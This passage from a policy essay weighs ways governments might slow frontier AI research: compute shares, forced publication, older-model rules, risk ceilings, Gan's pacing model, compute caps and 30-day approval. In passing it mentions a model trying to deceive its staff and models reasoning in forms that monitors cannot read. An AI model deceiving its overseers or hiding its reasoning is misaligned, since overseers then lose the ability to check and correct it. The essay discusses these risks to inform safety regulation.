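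The new agency would then have to write rules and support them with evidence and reasons that could withstand a lawsuit. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal, and the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency must respond to the comments, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. With a 60-day comment period, the two reviews and the comment period alone could last eight months. At the rate METR reported, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than fourfold in that time. If the agency wanted ten or more companies to answer the same questions, the Paperwork Reduction Act could add about seven months or more.

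Congress could exempt the agency from many of these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend. Agencies can also skip public comment when they have good cause, such as an emergency, but judges read that exception narrowly. One judge blocked the federal mask mandate for transport during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because, in the judge's view, the government lacked good cause to skip public comment.

Public comment lets small companies and outside scientists object to a rule that the largest developers helped to write, and written reasons help a court recognize when a decision was political. An agency without these steps could keep up with AI more easily, but its decisions would be more like the Commerce Department's handling of Fable. If Congress wanted both speed and accountability, it could let emergency rules take effect at once and expire after a few months unless the agency completed the normal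 process.

### Secret science

The strongest American precedent for controlling research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning restricted as soon as it exists, even if the scientist who produced it does not work for the government. Congress relaxed the system in 1954 so that companies could use nuclear research to build civilian reactors.

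Even before the law existed, withholding a single paper may have held back a weapons program. In 1940 physicists in America chose not to publish a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But the Germans also needed scarce materials, which would have limited them even if they had read the paper, whereas a company that already has chips could use a new training method straight away.

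The courts have hardly tested the born-secret rule. When *The Progressive* prepared to publish its article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, a federal judge ordered it not to. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much of the same information, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. Prosecutors also have a reason to avoid such cases, because proving in public that somebody leaked a secret can reveal more of it.

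Nuclear weapon design is a fairly narrow subject that most physicists can avoid. A similar rule for general AI training methods would cover the everyday work of thousands of researchers, who could break the law just by asking a colleague whether an idea was secret. The secrecy would also prevent outside experts from checking whether the board had classified a method because it was dangerous or because a favored company wanted to keep it from competitors.

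Patent law offers a more limited model. American officials have had some power to keep private inventions secret since 1917. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. An AI board could use similar orders for particular methods, which would restrict far less speech than making a whole field secret. But the patent system depends on inventors applying for patents. An AI company can keep a method secret without one, and a researcher who wants to share a method with everyone can post it online.

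## Which rules would need less case-by-case judgement?

A government could avoid many of these legal and political problems by regulating something easier to check than the likely result of an experiment. For instance, it could limit how a company divides its compute or how much it uses in one training run. Someone would still have to set the numbers and settle doubtful cases, but officials would make far fewer decisions, and outsiders could more easily tell when a decision was unfair.

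### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project published several rules in August 2026 that would need less case-by-case judgement. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers and none to improve their models. Another lets some research continue. In the project's example, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research.

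Nobody would review individual experiments, so officials could no longer wrongly refuse them. A company with 100,000 chips could do any capability research it liked on 5,000 of them. That would include any dangerous project that fitted on 5,000 chips, and about half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued needed no more than eight chips. The rule would slow capability research as a whole without singling out the most dangerous part.

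Inspectors would have to confirm that the customers' share served customers. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of what customers do. Auditors inside each company would check this, but readers of the project's proposals noted that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings were harmless and withdraw once an audit threatened its training plans. AI auditors would need a legal right of entry, as bank examiners have. One reader estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years, although another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

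A fixed percentage also allows more compute as companies buy chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 5% of its compute in two years will equal 80% of what it has today. The AI Futures Project concedes that fixed shares would gain most of their extra time while models were still fairly weak, when the time is least useful. The government could lower the shares as models improved, but it would need a reliable measure of capability.

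### Why publication discourages relabeling

If companies had to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety research, they would normally be tempted to label capability research as safety research, and officials would struggle to tell the difference. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of everything they run on that share, along with nearly all the code. Inspectors would then mostly check whether the work was public, which is much easier than deciding whether it was safety research.

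Publishing a method reduces what a company gains by mislabeling it. Suppose the training method from the earlier example earns $500 million only if the company keeps it secret for a year. If competitors copy it a month after publication, the company earns roughly a twelfth of that, or $42 million. With the same one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter mislabeling falls from $5 billion to about $420 million.

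The AI Futures Project argues that a company using its required share of compute for capability research would pay for all of that compute and share the benefits with every competitor. But the company has to spend the compute on published work anyway, so it still has a reason to choose a capability project if that gives it a month's lead and a safety project gives it none. To allow for this, the AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability research. The government would raise the minimum to 25% only once the rule was producing real safety work.

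Publication may also make the safety research less useful. Researchers learn most from experiments on the systems a company uses, but the company won't want to publish that code, so the researchers may work on a less realistic copy. The proposal would exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more redactions. The auditors would have to make sure any capability advance was still published, which would bring back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

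Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* raised a more basic objection. People could use a published method to improve models whose weights are already public, and no government could recall those models. One commenter pointed out that Google gave away the transformer, and argued that this kind of sharing has driven most progress in AI. Researchers may also publish because they like to get credit for their discoveries. According to another commenter, one of the scenario's authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation.

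The industry's history supports these critics. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Progress was also fast in those years. Publication looks more useful for enforcing a safety requirement than for slowing AI down.

### Making all research public

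The AI Futures Project's American proposals would require companies to publish their safety research but not the rest, because publishing everything would give away more to China. *AI 2040*, its scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, goes much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the scenario aims to slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

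Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the United States and China would make nearly all AI research public, including algorithms, code and records of training runs. Anyone could buy time in the research data centers and experiment on the newest models. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. To make the weights harder to steal, the data centers would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. Sending that much data at the permitted speed would take less than 12 days, so the limit would have to work alongside other security.

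The plan compares full publication with two more secretive arrangements. Researchers could work inside a secure site while auditors released partly censored reports, or researchers and auditors could live on the site and send out only finished models. The plan estimates, very roughly, that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under full publication, 47% with censored reports and 14% if nobody could leave. It still favors publication, on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger worry than secret projects. If everything is secret, the only experts who understand the newest systems work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate.

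Publication could also reduce the pressure to try risky designs. Many of today's models write out their reasoning in words, which lets people monitor it. A company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, so each company may feel it has to explore such designs in case a competitor does. If every company could see the others' research, none would need to explore these designs as a precaution.

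Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in Planned Obsolescence, thinks that full transparency would make the rules radically simpler to write and enforce. When METR investigated AI companies, it had to justify each question by showing how it related to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Companies could also censor what they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss the evidence.

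Cotra's praise is more credible because full transparency would partly replace the outside auditing that METR does. But Cotra expects governments to settle for auditing, since publication would wipe out some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world and much of America's lead over China. The transparency plan also acknowledges that companies might avoid tests likely to embarrass them if they couldn't keep the results private.

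### Older models for research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing a model to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months by the figures IFP cites, and about every 3.6 months by METR's November 2026 figures. A nine-month-old model could therefore complete tasks about 41% as long as the newest models can at the slower rate, and about 18% as long at the faster one.

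If a company had to release a new model to the public some time before its own research teams could use it, outsiders would have time to find the model's faults before the company used it to build the next one. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would slow research only slightly.

Inspectors would need to see which model each research team used and decide whether its work counted as AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to repair a billing system is clearly not doing AI research, but the case is less clear if the system stores experimental results. The rule doesn't block any particular project, but it slows harmless and dangerous research alike. An exemption for safety research would help, though officials would then have to decide what qualified. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if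 companies abused it, or allow AI-assisted safety research only on the published share of compute.

One reader objected that capabilities could build up during the nine months without real-world evidence about whether the models were safe. The reader also noted that it is hard to say when training ends, because companies keep adjusting models after release. If every adjustment restarted the nine months, fixing a security flaw could make a model unavailable for research. If none did, a company could keep improving an old model and call it the same one.

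### Rules that depend on measured capability

A government could instead restrict models that score above a certain level on capability tests. IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and setting a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, to making its models safer or to helping society withstand the risks. IFP hopes people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on a threshold, since the policy would have little effect if nobody reached it.

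Restrictions that began only when tests found a dangerous ability would avoid refusing harmless research today, but they might come too late if the tests missed one. Tests can also give conflicting results. In August 2026, Anthropic's results suggested that its newest models had begun to improve faster, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup. Officials could have reached opposite decisions depending on which results they trusted.

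The AI Futures Project would use a combined score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keep some of the tests private so that companies couldn't train for them. Inspectors would have to test unreleased models as well as public ones. A single score could still hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, so the government might need a separate threshold for skill at AI research.

### A ceiling on risk

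If governments could run it competently, the AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits the risk each company creates. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month.

Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe, if their risks were independent. The AI Futures Project admits this is enormous compared with aviation, where the American limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per flight-hour. It proposes the limit because it thinks getting the risk even that low could be extremely hard during very rapid progress.

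Unlike a fixed share of compute, a risk ceiling rewards companies for being careful. A company that chose a safer but less efficient design, or withdrew a model that had tried to deceive its staff, could continue with other research. With good assessors, a ceiling could reduce both false approvals and false refusals.

A risk ceiling needs fewer judgements than project review, but each one is harder. Monthly reports on three companies would mean 36 a year, against the 385 proposals a week that a research board might receive. But the assessors' accuracy would be hard to check. If the true risk were 1% a month for each company, there would be a 70% chance of no catastrophe in the first year. At 2% a month, the chance would still be 48%, so a year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of which estimate was right.

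Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press them for high estimates for a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks fixed compute shares are harder to abuse, because they apply to every company equally and a breach is easier to prove. It also warns that monthly estimates might not reward safety research that takes years to produce results.

### Gan's model of pacing

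Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a government could promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. Delay matters because a rival might catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to do so if American development stopped.

Gan models the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A company divides its growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly risk of catastrophe, expressed as a rate, is

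(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating the current model, *v* is how fast capability is rising, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, and *S* is the safety knowledge accumulated so far. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the risk. Slowing down reduces *v*, but the company also spends more months operating models that are already dangerous. The slowdown therefore helps mainly if safety researchers use the extra time well.

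The numbers, including an 18-month period at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe, are the AI Futures Project's judgements. They describe a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%.

Without any safety knowledge, the risk from the most advanced model in this scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17.2 months in total. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not stay under both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay, whatever rule it followed.

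If safety research is 69% as productive as Gan assumes, one plan does keep them. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI at its original pace while putting all its spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers get nothing for the full 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose only 4.1% of that value under another version of the plan, which also has an 8% chance of catastrophe.

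If safety research is less productive than assumed, development under minimum compute shares, a fixed rule, still finishes on the same date but the risk is higher. A risk ceiling keeps the risk down but makes development take longer. The delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the rule about older models by 16.8, because companies would spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing from the delay.

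Gan set each of these rules to cause a year's delay, so the settings differ from the AI Futures Project's examples. Research models had to be 21 months old instead of nine, and capability research got 7.7% of compute instead of 5%. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, minimum shares always reduced the chance of catastrophe, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The risk ceiling's effect ranged from raising the chance by 24 points to lowering it by 74, and the older-model rule's effect ranged from raising it by 12 points to lowering it by 36.

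Gan also describes what officials would have to observe under six rules. The last column of the table adds the judgements they would still have to make.

| Rule | What officials must observe | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | How companies classify their compute, and the published safety research | Which work serves customers, and what researchers may redact |
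| Pause with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Whether customers' work is really research for the company |
| Pause with safety research continuing | That capability research has stopped and safety compute goes to safety research | Which research counts as safety |
| Older models for research | Which model does capability research | Which tasks count as AI research, and when training ended |
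| Minimum share for safety only, taken from customers | How companies classify their compute, and the published safety research | What researchers may redact |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk, as outside assessors judge it | Nearly everything |

The model assumes that companies obey, that officials can measure the risk and, in the main results, that safety knowledge gained on today's models remains fully useful for stronger ones. If half of that knowledge did not carry over, spending a year on safety first would no longer be enough at the assumed productivity.

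The model also leaves out the rival's own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country that starts six months behind and keeps racing. In that scenario, a risk ceiling or an older-model rule lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's risk. Both rules cause most of their delay late, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly.

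### Compute limits and risk tiers

A ban on training runs above a fixed size requires less judgement than any of these rules. Barnett describes a version based on the draft treaty, in which inspectors would track new chip production, count existing chips and check whether those chips were being used to train a model or run a finished one. Another commenter on *AI 2040* trusts governments more with this than with controlling algorithms, because chips, factories and the machines that make chips are physical objects.

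The limit would prevent false approvals of the largest training runs, whatever applicants said about safety. But it would also stop harmless large runs and miss dangerous ones below the limit. Better algorithms make these misses a bigger problem every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore match today's runs of 10²⁵ after about two years at the slowest rate, or less than seven months at the fastest.

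Governments could keep lowering the limit, but would then have to find and monitor smaller groups of chips. If an ordinary computer's graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model, the approach would probably fail. Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would also require some restrictions on research, and officials would again have to decide which research to restrict.

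Risk tiers reduce the number of decisions by setting rules for whole categories. The *AI 2040* transparency plan uses three tiers for running models. AI systems that do AI research would have to run in the monitored research data centers under special controls. Systems working on robots, chip manufacturing or research that could help cause a pandemic could run elsewhere but would have to keep records. Everything else would face only ordinary safeguards, and models behind the frontier could run without keeping users' data.

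A research board could exempt small experiments, require notice of medium-sized ones and review only the largest. This would prevent many false refusals and shorten the queue. Applicants would have a reason to split a large experiment into several small ones, so inspectors would need to add up related work. The board would also need to revise the tiers regularly, because an experiment that was small enough to be safe two years ago might now produce a far more capable model.

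### Approval after 30 days

American drug law limits delay in another way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". According to the FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations*, the procedures for ordering a hold take account of how little time reviewers have.

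Even when the FDA's silence would let a trial begin, an institutional review board must also approve the study, according to Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*. Trials that make an exception to informed consent need the FDA's written permission instead, and the agency has 30 days to decide, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)*.

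The same rule would keep AI researchers from waiting indefinitely, but an overworked board would let some proposals through without reading them. If a board received 11 proposals a week and could review 10, about 52 a year would eventually go ahead unread. If one proposal in 50 is dangerous and the unread ones are typical, about one dangerous project a year would go ahead unread. The board could reduce that risk by reading the riskiest-looking proposals first.

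Under automatic approval, inspectors would need to know when each complete application arrived and whether the research matched it. The main drawback is that more research would be wrongly approved, which matters less if the board can stop an experiment before its results spread. Automatic approval therefore suits small, closely monitored experiments much better than the release of a model or the publication of a powerful method.

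### Three rules and the checklist method

Suppose the company with the checklist method has 100,000 chips and would need 2,000 of them for a month to test the method on a model ten times larger.

With minimum compute shares, the company can test the method without asking anyone, and officials don't have to decide whether instruction-following is safety research. To keep the results secret, the company must use 40% of the 5,000 chips it has for capability research that month and postpone other experiments. If it uses the safety share instead, the test takes only 8% of the 25,000 chips there, but competitors can read the results. This gives the company a reason to use the safety share, which would spread the method to everyone even if it turned out to be dangerous.

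If the government instead requires older models for research, the rule mainly affects the second model, which writes the checklists and must have finished training at least nine months ago. That may not matter much, because an older model can probably still write an item such as "do not delete any files". The team can train the larger model and then use the method on the company's best one. The company can sell the result immediately but can't use it for AI research for another nine months. If the team uses the checklist method to retrain a model that is already old enough, officials have to decide whether the nine months start again.

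Under a 30-day approval rule, the team could begin the larger experiment 30 days after submitting its plan if the board had not responded. Before using the method on its best model, the company would need written permission, as drug companies do for trials run without participants' consent. By then the board would have results from the larger model and could compare the gain in obedience with any gain in programming or other skills. The board would still have to judge how much capability was too much, but only once, and with better evidence than it had at the start.
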